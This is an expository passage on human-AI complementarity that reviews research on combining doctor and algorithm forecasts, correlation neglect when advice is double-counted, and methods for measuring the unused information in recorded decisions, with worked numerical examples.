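The exception for certainty suggests a workable design in which one party decides and the other overrules it only when certain. If the radiologist decides and the software overrules her only at 0% or 100%, the pair is right about 31 patients at North and 18 at South. At each hospital, that is more than either gets right alone. Peng and colleagues describe this as one party catching the other's "obvious" errors. Near-certainty is not enough, because a forecast of 95% may be far too high for the patients on whom the two parties disagree. The software must also be right every time it reports 100%, which is not guaranteed if it rounds 97% up.

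Combining two forecasts safely generally requires some knowledge of how their errors relate. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) measures the value of such knowledge by comparing the squared error of someone who sees only the two forecasts with that of someone who knows everything the forecasters know. Without any assumptions, no rule can guarantee a gap below 0.25, which always answering 50% also achieves. The worst case is the exclusive-or problem, where both forecasts are always 50%.

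If the two signals are independent given the state, the worst-case gap is much smaller. The correct odds are then the product of the two forecasts' odds divided by the prior odds. The person combining them doesn't know the prior, but can use the average of the two forecasts in its place. For forecasts of 40% and 80%, this gives odds of (2/3 × 4)/1.5, or a probability of 64%. Arieli and colleagues show that this procedure never does more than 0.026 worse than full knowledge, and that no procedure can guarantee a gap below about 0.0225. With many independent forecasters, the worst-case gap climbs back towards 0.25, because the formula divides by the prior odds once for every additional forecaster, which compounds any error in the guessed prior.

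Independence is hard to ensure between a radiologist and software trained on radiologists' labels. The alternative is to learn from outcomes. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) design a procedure in which two parties who see different data exchange and revise predictions over several rounds, then learn the true answer before the next case. Each party learns to be accurate within each group of cases that share the same previous prediction from its partner, which is close to what cross-calibration requires. Their final predictions become about as accurate as those of the best predictor in a chosen class, such as linear functions, that uses both parties' data. The guarantee requires that whenever a predictor with both parties' data could beat a constant guess, at least one party could also beat a constant guess alone. The exclusive-or problem violates this condition,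 so neither party has an informative prediction to share.

A hospital could also train a program to choose between the radiologist and the diagnostic software for each patient. If answers are scored only as correct or incorrect, the ideal policy sends a case to the radiologist when her chance of being right exceeds the software's confidence in its own best answer. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, show that the program must then distinguish in detail between cases where the radiologist is better and cases where the software is. The more expert the radiologist is, the more detail the program needs. If she relies on information it cannot observe, such as a conversation with the patient, no amount of training data on the scans will be enough.

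### Weighting the doctor and the algorithm

People rarely follow an explicit rule, and a doctor may lean on an algorithm heavily for some patients and ignore it for others. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, model this with a weight that can vary from one type of case to another. For each type, the doctor alone has an average loss h and the algorithm alone has an average loss a. The doctor using the algorithm has the loss

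w·h + (1 − w)·a,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the doctor's own judgment.

The model applies its weights to the two parties' losses rather than their predictions, so it excludes gains from errors that cancel within a case. If the doctor rates a disease one grade too severe and the algorithm rates it one grade too mild, averaging their ratings gives the exact answer, but the combined loss in the model is still one grade. Complementarity in this model can come only from relying on the better party for each type of case.

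A fixed weight therefore never produces complementarity. If w is the same for every type, the average combined loss is w·H + (1 − w)·A, where H and A are the two parties' overall losses, and this can't be lower than both H and A. Complementarity is also impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type.

For the general condition, suppose that the algorithm has the lower overall loss. The combined loss equals A plus the average of w(h − a), so the team beats the algorithm when the average of w(a − h) is positive. Splitting that average into a covariance and a product of averages gives

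Cov(w, a − h) > (H − A) · (average w).

To improve on an algorithm that is more accurate overall, a doctor must give her own judgment more weight where the algorithm does comparatively badly, by enough to make up for her larger average error. Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with doctors who grade disease severity from 0 to 5 and are off by 0.75 grades on average, while the algorithm is off by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and the average weight on the doctor's judgment is 0.5 in each scenario. The covariance between that weight and the algorithm's error minus the doctor's must therefore exceed 0.125, which is the average weight multiplied by the 0.25-grade difference in average error.

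| Scenario | Doctor's loss on types 1 and 2 | Algorithm's loss | Weight on the doctor | Covariance | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | −0.160 | 0.785 |
| 2 | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.100 | 0.525 |
| 3 | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.450 |

In scenario 1, the doctor trusts the wrong party on both types and does worse than if she had worked alone. In scenario 2, she favors the right party on each type but not strongly enough, although perfect choices would have reduced the loss to 0.425. Scenario 3 uses the same weights as scenario 2 but succeeds because the two parties' losses differ more from one type to the other. The two parties can still find the same patients difficult. Donahue and colleagues reach the same 0.45 in an example where both do worse on type 1.

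Scenario 3 raises the loss for type 2 patients from 0.35, with the doctor alone, to 0.46. In this model, complementarity can never lower the loss below the doctor's for every type of patient. For that to happen, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and then the team could not beat the algorithm.

Before buying software, a hospital can apply the impossibility results by checking in test data whether the software is better on every type of patient. The covariance condition is harder to apply in advance because nobody knows the weights until doctors have used the software for a while.

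### A weaker partner with different errors

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, do allow errors to cancel within a case. In their model, a person or a machine classifying an image forms an internal score for each possible label. The scores are noisy, but the correct label gets a higher score on average. Call this average advantage, in units of the noise, the classifier's strength: d_H for the person and d_M for the machine. The noise in their scores has a correlation ρ. When a computer combines the two optimally, the strength r of the pair is given by

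r² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ·d_H·d_M) / (1 − ρ²),

and the pair's accuracy rises with r. Subtracting d_H² shows what the machine adds to the person:

r² − d_H² = (d_M − ρ·d_H)² / (1 − ρ²).

The gain in r² from adding the machine's judgment is never negative, as Good's theorem implies. It is zero when the machine's strength is exactly ρ times the person's. A machine 70% as strong as the person adds nothing when their judgments have a correlation of 0.7, but it raises r² by 11% at a correlation of 0.4 and by 49% at zero.

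Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person and a machine together are more accurate than two people and also more accurate than two machines, not that they beat the best single member. To find out when this happens, they distorted 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, each at four levels of noise. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and ran five image-recognition networks from the 2010s on the same pictures.

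The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, but around 0.7 between two people or two machines. Mixed pairs were often the most accurate, but only when the person and machine were fairly evenly matched. With the correlations Steyvers and colleagues used for their predictions (0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for people and 0.71 for machines), the formula implies that a mixed pair is best when the machine's strength is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. Below this range two people do better, and above it two machines do.

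Confidence also mattered. At the highest noise level, mixed pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the computer used both parties' confidence and corrected for each one's habitual mistakes, compared with 63.6% when it used only their chosen labels, without that correction.

These results can guide design. A hospital could estimate strengths and correlations from a sample of cases with known answers, then choose the partner with the higher r. The results don't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, since the computer learned the joint behaviour of both parties from labelled images. The computer also combined the judgments, so the accuracies don't show what a person would do after seeing the machine's answer.

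Often there are no labelled cases yet. A scientist can ask a language model to forecast a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but running them to check the forecasts takes years. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can use the AI forecasts without risk. She knows how her own forecasts relate to the truth and to the AI forecasts, but not how the AI forecasts relate to the truth. She wants a rule that beats her own forecast in every situation she considers possible. For numerical forecasts scored by squared error, there is such a rule exactly when

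γ < δ · (share of the variance in her forecasts that is noise).

Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI forecast and the truth that she thinks possible, and γ is the highest possible covariance between the two parties' errors. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough to justify using the AI forecast. If they are positively correlated and a quarter of the variance in her forecasts is noise, δ must be more than four times γ. So the better her forecasts are, the harder it is to justify using the AI forecast. If she knew the joint distribution, though, almost any new information in the AI forecast would help.

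Byun and Wilder then measured the error correlation, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. It was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. A prompt that asked for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34. The second was the only negative correlation any of their prompts produced, and even in that case the safe rule had only about 6% less squared error than the best forecast from human judgment alone.

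### Counting right and wrong answers

Campagner and colleagues make no assumptions about how the person or the AI system reaches a judgment, or how the team combines the two. They only record whether the person's first answer, the AI answer and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). With two possible answers, this gives eight patterns. The last column shows an invented example with 100 patients, in which the person judges 80 correctly and the AI system 85.

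| Pattern (person, AI, final) | What happened | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | all three wrong | 5 |
| 001 | the team corrects an error that both made | 0 |
| 010 | the team wrongly follows the person | 6 |
| 011 | the team rightly follows the AI | 9 |
| 100 | the team wrongly follows the AI | 4 |
| 101 | the team rightly follows the person | 6 |
| 110 | the team rejects an answer that both had right | 0 |
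| 111 | all three right | 70 |

The team is right in the four patterns that end in 1, and the AI system is right in the four with 1 in the middle. Two patterns appear in both groups and cancel, so the team beats the AI system when

Pr(001) + Pr(101) > Pr(010) + Pr(110).

The same subtraction for the person gives

Pr(001) + Pr(011) > Pr(100) + Pr(110).

If the team keeps every answer on which the person and the AI system agree, patterns 001 and 110 never occur, and the conditions reduce to Pr(101) > Pr(010) and Pr(011) > Pr(100). The first, which Campagner and colleagues call "Human Correction", requires the person to be right more often than wrong when the team sides with the person in a disagreement. The second, "Algorithmic Correction", requires the same of the AI system when the team sides with it. Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for complementarity. If the AI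 system is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because a team that beats the AI system also beats the person.

A team's accuracy depends on both how often it rightly sides with the person and how often it wrongly does so. The team in the table resolves 15 of its 25 disagreements correctly, but it sides with the person 12 times and is right in only six of them. It therefore gets 85 correct answers, the same as the AI system alone. If it rightly sided with the person seven times and wrongly only four times, it would get 88.

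The table also shows why a common test of good reliance on AI can mislead. The test requires people to accept correct advice more often than they reject it, and to reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. The team passes the first part nine to six and the second six to four, but does not achieve complementarity.

Without that assumption, the team can also gain or lose by overturning answers on which both members agreed. The net damage from doing so is D = Pr(110) − Pr(001). Rearranging the two inequalities shows that the team beats both members exactly when Pr(101) − Pr(010) and Pr(011) − Pr(100) are each greater than D. This general condition is Theorem 4 in Campagner and colleagues' paper. D can be negative, which means a net gain. For example, if the team in the table also corrected three of the five shared errors and spoiled one of the 70 shared correct answers, it would gain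 two correct answers, for a total of 87, and beat the AI system.

These conditions are accounting identities, so they hold for any team, but like the yes-or-no test of complementarity, they can be checked only after the diagnoses are confirmed. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven clinical datasets and propose using them as training targets and to monitor systems in use. They are more informative for that purpose than overall accuracy because they show which kind of disagreement the team gets wrong.

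The averaging rule fails at North because it is right in only two of the five disagreements where it sides with the radiologist and two of the five where it sides with the software. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore covers more than rules that consider only the two parties' overall accuracies, which is how Campagner and colleagues describe it, since the averaging rule uses both probabilities for every patient and still fails. To meet the two conditions reliably, a team needs information beyond the two forecasts, such as a record of past disagreements or facts about the patient that help show which party is wrong.

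## What happens when shared evidence is counted twice

A doctor and a diagnostic program often work from the same test result. If the doctor takes the program's agreement as independent confirmation, she counts that result twice and becomes more confident than the evidence justifies. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, which Saurabh Amin and five colleagues released in February 2026, models this mistake and derives the conditions under which it makes AI advice harmful.

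The model starts from an identity for what advice does to a person's payoff:

realised gain = [R(Z and S) − R(Z)] − penalty for misuse

The term in brackets is the complementary information value of the advice. The penalty is the average distance between the decision the person makes and the best decision given both sources. When the penalty is larger than that value, the person does worse with the advice than without it.

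The identity calculates the penalty, meaning the person's shortfall, from the two decisions alone. This works only for a family known as Bregman losses, although the shortfall can be defined for any payoff. Squared error belongs to the family, and its penalty is the average squared difference between the best estimate and the person's estimate. The best estimate's remaining error is uncorrelated with anything computed from Z and S, so the person's average squared error equals the best estimate's average squared error plus this penalty. Logarithmic loss, a common score for probability forecasts, also belongs, and its penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The share of correct diagnoses is not in the family. A doctor who believes 90% when the evidence supports 60% still makes the same diagnosis, so her distorted belief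 doesn't reduce her share of correct diagnoses.

The identity also assumes that the unaided person makes the best use of her own evidence. Someone who misuses Z, like the walker who took badly calibrated rain forecasts at face value, could gain more from advice than the bracket allows, because the advice might also correct that mistake.

### A common pool of evidence

To quantify the two terms, Amin and colleagues assume that the state Y is a quantity, such as how many days a patient will need in hospital, and that the loss is squared error. All evidence comes from one pool of cues. Each cue is a noisy indication of Y, and the cues' errors are independent and normally distributed. The person averages her cues to get Z, and the AI system averages its cues to get S. Some cues may be in both sets.

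The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, so it grows in proportion to the number of cues. Let τ_0 be the precision of the prior, τ_Z that of the person's estimate and τ_S that of the AI estimate. Precisions of independent sources add, and the lowest possible expected loss is one divided by their sum. The person alone therefore has an expected loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_Z).

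The overlap coefficient is

λ = (cues that both have) / (cues that the AI system has).

If a doctor and a program have 100 cues each and share 67, the overlap is 0.67. To find what the program adds, one can split its estimate into a part that the doctor's estimate predicts and a new part N:

S = λZ + (1 − λ)N.

Given the state, N is independent of Z. The variance of S is then λ²/τ_Z + (1 − λ)²/τ_N, and solving for the precision of the new part gives

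τ_N = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_S − λ²/τ_Z).

A person who uses the advice perfectly has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_Z + τ_N). The AI system's precision affects her loss only through τ_N.

If 100 cues have a precision of 1, τ_N in the example is 0.33²/(1 − 0.67²), or about 0.20. The program's 33 new cues would have a precision of 0.33 if the doctor could see them separately. She gets less because the program reports only their average with 67 cues she already has. A program that reported the average of just the 33 new cues would be a third as precise on its own but more useful to her.

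### The evidence for correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it at the University of Bonn by asking people to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an unbiased but noisy signal. One group saw all four signals. The other saw computer A's signal and three averages, each of A's signal and one other computer's. The second group could work out the original signals by simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information.

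In one task, the first group saw the signals 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. The first group's median estimate was 7.95. The second group's was 9.2, about two-thirds of the way from the correct estimate of 7.75 to the naive one of 9.88. The true number was 10, so neglecting the overlap happened to help in this task, but it lowered people's earnings over all ten tasks. Tripling the stakes made no difference.

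In the online appendix to the final version of their study, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) score each participant from 0, for someone who removes the repetition completely, to 1, for someone who takes every number at face value. The median was 0.68, but scores varied widely. A statistical model with two types classed about 17% of participants as nearly free of the mistake and the rest as averaging 0.79. In a less complex version of the task, the median fell to zero, and they therefore treat complexity as central to explaining the mistake.

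The participants knew exactly how the averages were made and answered control questions about it. A doctor rarely knows which facts a program used, so she is less likely to be able to correct for the repetition. Amin and colleagues also cite evidence that radiologists neglect correlation when they use AI predictions.

### The loss from double-counting

In the model, the person makes only this one mistake. She knows how precise each source is and weights the prior, her own estimate and the AI estimate by their precisions, as would be right if they were independent. Write T for τ_0 + τ_Z + τ_S. Independent errors would give her a loss of 1/T. But the errors in Z and S have a covariance of λ/τ_Z, which adds a second term:

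loss with double-counting = 1/T + 2λτ_S/T².

Suppose the prior and the person's estimate both have precision 1 and the overlap is 0.67. The table gives the expected losses at three levels of AI precision. The last two rows are the terms of the identity, rounded.

| AI precision | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Person with advice, double-counting | 0.510 | 0.482 | 0.456 |
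| Person with advice, perfect use | 0.487 | 0.455 | 0.415 |
| Most that the advice could add | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.085 |
| Penalty for misuse | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.042 |

At an AI precision of 0.4, the advice contains useful information, but the penalty outweighs it, so the person does worse than she would alone. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because she is wrong about how the sources relate. At 1.0, she does better than either source alone but gets well under half of the available gain. At 1.4, she still benefits from the advice, but the AI system alone would do better.

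The program that reports only its 33 new cues has zero overlap, so a person who treats it as independent makes no mistake. Her loss is 1/2.33, or 0.429, compared with 0.482 when she uses the program with all 100 cues. For this reason, Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss.

### Impairment, complementarity and automation

Amin and colleagues distinguish three regimes by which of the three losses is lowest. In the impairment regime, the person does best alone, and advice makes her decisions worse. In the complementarity regime, the person does best with advice. In the automation regime, the AI system does best alone.

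Advice from a very weak AI system changes the person's loss by approximately

(2λ − 1)τ_S / (τ_0 + τ_Z)².

This is negative, and so an improvement, when less than half of the AI system's evidence is already known to the person. In that case advice helps at every level of AI precision. With an overlap above one half, it helps only if

τ_S > (2λ − 1)(τ_0 + τ_Z).

As the AI system improves further, it eventually overtakes the person it advises. If the overlap is above a second cutoff,

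1/2 + τ_Z / (2(τ_0 + τ_Z)),

the AI system becomes better than the unaided person before its advice becomes useful to her. There is then no complementarity at any level of AI precision. When the prior and the person's estimate both have precision 1, the cutoff is 0.75. The table shows the best option for one overlap in each range.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with advice is best | AI alone is best |
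|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | AI precision up to 1.55 | 1.55 to 2.22 |
| 0.67 | up to 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | 1.10 to 1.49 |
| 0.85 | up to 1 | never | 1 to 1.18 |

The last column stops at τ_Z/λ because, beyond that, there would be more shared cues than the person has in total. At an overlap of 0.85, a person and an AI system of equal precision each have a loss of 0.500 alone, but the person's loss rises to 0.522 with advice.

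These boundaries depend heavily on the prior. When the person and the AI system are equally precise, both the best estimate and double-counting give them equal weight, whatever the overlap, but double-counting gives the prior too little. At an overlap of 0.67, double-counting gives one third of the weight each to the prior, the person and the AI system, while the best estimate gives 45% to the prior and 27% to each of the other two. Without prior information, the second cutoff rises to 1, and the complementarity range at an overlap of 0.67 widens to 0.34–1.31.

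People may not use the prior well even without advice. In a version of Enke and Zimmermann's experiment that gave participants a prior, the group with independent signals ignored it almost completely. In the worked case, advice from an AI system of precision 0.4 reduces the loss of a person who ignores the prior from 1.0 to 0.988, although the same advice harms an otherwise ideal person. The impairment regime may therefore be smaller in practice than the model suggests.

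### Yes-or-no decisions and distrust of AI

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), Kong, Lyu and the same four co-authors extend the model to yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, double-counting makes the person's probabilities too extreme, but it doesn't change her decisions when she and the AI system are equally capable. Complementarity is then possible at any overlap below 1. If one answer is more likely beforehand, as with a rare disease, there is again a range of overlaps where complementarity is impossible.

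The extended model also allows the person to distrust the AI system. She multiplies the weight on its evidence by a trust factor β, where 1 means no discount. For a person who ignores overlap completely, advice can do harm only if

λ > 1 − β/2.

At full trust this is again one half, but at β = 0.5 it is 0.75. Distrust limits the damage from double-counting because the person gives the repeated evidence less weight. But the person also underuses new evidence, so a strong AI system overtakes them sooner. Full trust is therefore not always the best target when training someone who double-counts.

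Kong and colleagues used ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, to estimate how people weigh advice. Each worker answered alone, then consulted either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024, and answered again. They analyzed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI help.

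| | Workers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

GPT-4o was significantly better alone, but for Llama the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The workers' main mistake was distrusting the AI evidence, which they gave little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved (estimated β = 0.285). The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but gave no reliable estimate of how much the workers allowed for overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, their estimated awareness of it was 0.315 by one method and 1 by another.

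Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the AI answer using the worker's confidence and the AI system's usual accuracy on the question. It raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 with Llama. Their explanation is that the workers could read and judge the AI system's reasoning, while the rule could not. This may also explain why the model underestimates how well the workers did with Llama. With the estimated precisions and trust, its formula puts both AI systems in the automation regime, although the workers with Llama did as well as Llama alone.

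### The claim that automation is unavoidable

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI systems keep improving and people's use of them does not. This conclusion holds only if the person never learns to correct her mistake and the overlap stays fixed as AI improves.

A person who learned to use both sources perfectly could never do worse than the AI system alone. She could learn the right weights from a long enough record of estimates and outcomes, without knowing which cues the sources share. But double-counting is hard to notice from outcomes because it produces overestimates about as often as underestimates. Enke and Zimmermann ran an experimental market in which traders learned the true value after each of ten rounds, and their median neglect was still 0.69. Ten rounds are few, though, and feedback has helped people in some experiments with AI advice.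 Amin and colleagues leave learning over repeated use to future work.

Learning can also come too late to matter much. In the worked case, once the AI system's precision reaches 1.4, it has 94% of the person's cues, and perfect use gives a loss of 0.415, against 0.417 for the AI system alone. A hospital that has to pay for the doctor's time might reasonably leave her out even if she makes no mistakes.

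The claim needs a further condition, which follows from the formula for the automation threshold. The AI system alone beats a person who double-counts only if

(share of the person's cues that the AI system has) > 1/2 + τ_Z / (2(τ_0 + τ_S)).

The right-hand side is always above one half, so automation is never the best option in this model if the program has access to fewer than half of the doctor's cues. This can happen when most of her cues come from examining and talking to the patient. Suppose a doctor has 100 cues, 40 of which are in the hospital's records, and the records contain 400 cues in all. With the same prior as before, a program that uses all 400 has a loss of 0.200 on its own. The doctor has a loss of 0.189 when she combines the program's advice with her own cues, even though she counts the 40 shared cues twice.

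This protection disappears if the person distrusts the AI system enough. In the yes-or-no model with equally likely answers and a β of 0.285, an AI system with more than 2.3 times the person's precision does better alone, even if they share no evidence.

Amin and colleagues argue that overlap should stay roughly stable from one generation of AI to the next, provided the sources of training data, such as web text, stay the same. If an AI system draws its cues at random from a fixed pool, and a person has 30% of that pool, she will already have about 30% of the system's cues, whether it has drawn a hundred or a thousand. A better system that draws more cues therefore gains new and familiar evidence in the same proportion.

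They acknowledge that new sensors or changes in how people work would break this pattern. A monitor that records a patient's breathing all night would lower the overlap by giving the program evidence the doctor doesn't have. The program could keep improving this way without ever reaching half of the doctor's cues. A microphone in the consulting room would raise the overlap by giving the program what the patient tells the doctor, bringing automation closer. Overlap could also fall if doctors left scans to the program and spent the time with patients, though the doctors' estimates might then become less precise.

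Real AI systems also don't draw their evidence at random. Kong and colleagues estimated overlap from how human and AI accuracy varied across the ChatBench questions. The estimate was 0.13 for Llama and 0.07 for GPT-4o, so a larger share of the evidence from GPT-4o, the stronger system, was new. By subject, overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning. Neither version of the model predicts that advice would harm the workers at these levels of overlap. But a second method, which inferred overlap from the workers' behaviour, gave 0.37 for Llama and 0.48 for GPT-4o, reversing the order. Kong and colleagues prefer the first method because it is more direct, but it relies on the average accuracy of all workers on each question and cannot show what any one worker knew.

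## Finding unused information in recorded decisions

Kong and colleagues inferred overlap from a model of how people weigh evidence. An analyst can estimate the complementary information value without such a model, using only a record of the recommendation Z, the second source S and the state Y for each past case.

### Estimation from past cases

Guo and colleagues train one prediction model to estimate the probability of each state from the recommendation alone, and another to estimate it from the recommendation and the second source together. They then turn to cases that neither model has seen. For case i, let d_i be the best action under the model with both sources, and d′_i the best action under the model with the recommendation alone. The estimate is the average difference in payoff, given what actually happened:

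(1/n) Σ_i [U(d_i, y_i) − U(d′_i, y_i)].

The cases need to be new because a flexible model can memorise its training cases. If S is a patient's record number, for example, the model could memorise which numbers belong to sick patients, and S would appear to have the value of perfect information on those cases. The number is useless for new patients. Because the model may have learned chance patterns, the estimate on new patients can even be negative, although R(Z and S) is never below R(Z).

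On new cases, both models tend to achieve less than the best attainable payoff. The model with two sources usually falls further short because it has more to learn, so the estimate is more often too low than too high. It can be too high if the model for Z alone is too crude, for example a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, because the estimate then includes improvement that comes only from correcting that poor fit.

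The average can hide large differences between cases. For a single case, Guo and colleagues calculate the gain from its report by averaging over past cases with the same report. In the umbrella problem, a source S that is right 90% of the time adds an average of 6.5 points a day to the 80% forecast. S forecasts rain on 34 days in 100 and saves 260 points on those days, or 7.6 a day. On the other 66 days it saves 390 points, or 5.9 a day. If a report can take many values, such as a temperature to a tenth of a degree, few past cases will have the same report, and the calculated gain becomes unreliable.

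Guo and colleagues also calculate the effect of acting on the wrong report. A walker told "dry" on the days when S forecasts rain would do 61 points a day worse than with Z alone. Such comparisons can identify which inputs make an AI prediction useful to a person. Guo and colleagues tested explanations based on these comparisons in an experiment on house prices.

When the state is yes-or-no and doctors disagree about the payoff, the analyst can repeat the estimate at every threshold for action, as in the comparison of the two readers. At a threshold of 20%, for instance, missing a sick patient counts as four times as bad as treating a healthy one. Checking every threshold is enough because any decision problem has an equivalent proper scoring rule (a payoff for probability forecasts that makes it optimal to report one's true belief), and every such rule is a weighted mix of payoffs that each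 have a single threshold.

### Chest X-rays and deepfakes

Guo and colleagues applied the procedure to chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The state was whether a patient had cardiac dysfunction, as judged by two blood tests. They trained five image models on 12,228 X-rays and estimated the values on another 12,229. A rule-based program converted the radiologists' written reports into labels that marked each symptom as present, absent or uncertain. The payoff was one minus the squared error of the forecast.

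Each of the five models added at least 20% of the available value to the radiologists' labels, where the available value is that of the labels and all five models' predictions combined. The labels also added value to every model. VisionTransformer added the most to the labels and Inception-v3 the least at every threshold Guo and colleagues tried, in steps of 0.01. However, the differences were small, and the results at different thresholds are not independent confirmations, because they all use data from the same patients.

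The 20% is value that is missing from the labels. The radiologists may still have used some of the information behind it, because a coarse label doesn't show everything they considered.

Suppose a radiologist judges 100 patients by a single finding, which implies a 90% chance of disease for 30 of them, 60% for another 30 and 10% for the other 40. She calls the first 60 sick. The best forecast from her answers alone is 75% for those 60 and 10% for the rest, which has a mean squared error of 0.149. Adding the finding lowers the error to 0.135. About 12% of the finding's value would therefore count as unused under the procedure, although she used it for every patient. If the payoff were the share of correct diagnoses, the finding would add nothing to her answers.

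When the yes-or-no answer is the second source, the error is in the opposite direction. The record omits the radiologist's confidence, which she could have supplied, so the estimate understates what she would add to a model.

The deepfake data largely avoid this problem, because people answered on a percentage scale. In an experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, 5,524 online participants judged how likely a video was to be fake. They answered once alone and again after seeing the prediction of a computer-vision model that was about 65% accurate. Guo and colleagues compared the value of three sets of answers with the value of all the recorded information, which included seven hand-labelled video features, such as blurriness and flickering faces.

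| Answers | Share of the available value |
|---|---|
| AI predictions | about 65% |
| People alone | about 15% |
| People who had seen the AI prediction | about 30% |

These shares measure what an ideal reader could extract from the answers, so the participants' own scores could be even lower. Copying the AI prediction every time would have produced answers with 65% of the total value. The participants' second answers therefore lost more than half of the information in the prediction they had just seen. The shares also depend on the list of features, because the total leaves out anything else in the videos that might reveal a fake.

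The features suggest where people could improve. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier analysis of the same data, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that a flickering face added more to people's answers than any other feature did, but added the least to the AI predictions. Teaching people to look for flicker might therefore help. The presence of a person with dark skin added more to the AI predictions than to people's answers, so the researchers infer that people already relied on it. That inference is less secure, because people may have responded to something that tends to accompany this feature, such as the lighting.

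Seeing the AI prediction barely changed how much the features could add to people's answers, apart from a slight drop for flicker. People probably gave the predictions too little weight or followed them in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues take the small change as a sign that people simply relied on the predictions without processing the information in them. But in that case, people's answers would have taken on most of what the model had picked up about flicker, and flicker would have had little left to add.

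The estimates also depend on the prediction model. Guo and colleagues used three standard methods to estimate the value of the X-ray information, starting from no recommendation. The estimate was 0.076 with a neural network, 0.086 with linear regression and 0.108 with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The neural network had the best payoff but the lowest value. The method with the best payoff should also give the highest value, because the payoff with no information should be the same for all three. If the payoffs and values come from the same patients, part of the spread must come from differences in the payoff with no information.

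Guo and colleagues recommend choosing a well-calibrated model and prove a bound to support this. For payoffs between 0 and 1, correcting the model's choice of actions in hindsight could raise the estimate by at most twice the model's average calibration error. For the neural network, this bound is 0.072, nearly as large as the estimate. Good calibration is also not enough on its own, because a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but yields an estimate of zero for the value of any source.

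A dataset can contain fewer cases than recorded decisions. Thousands of people judged a shared set of deepfake videos, but a thousand answers about one video count as only one case because they share one correct label. If only one video has an AI score of 37%, a prediction model can learn that "37%" means "fake", which makes the score look more informative than it is. Analysts can prevent this by putting all the answers about a video in either the training data or the test data, not both.

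### Patients who look the same to an algorithm

A hospital may want to know whether its doctors add anything to an algorithm before estimating how much they add. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. If two patients have identical data, any algorithm that uses only those data must make the same prediction for both. If the doctor has no other useful information, swapping her decisions between the two patients should be as likely to improve the results as to worsen them. The test swaps decisions at random within many such pairs, repeats this 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

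Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency rooms of three hospitals, where physicians had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Guidelines allow physicians to send home patients who score 0 or 1. An admission counted as correct if the patient had an adverse outcome: urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome.

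| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those with an adverse outcome | Sent home, of those without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was more accurate than the physicians, but the test found strong evidence that the physicians had information the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions made a difference in only 44, because in the others both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. In 42 of those 44, the physician had admitted the patient who later had an adverse outcome and sent the other home. With only 100 pairs, swapping made a difference in six, and five of those favoured the physicians, which was not statistically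 significant (p = 0.061).

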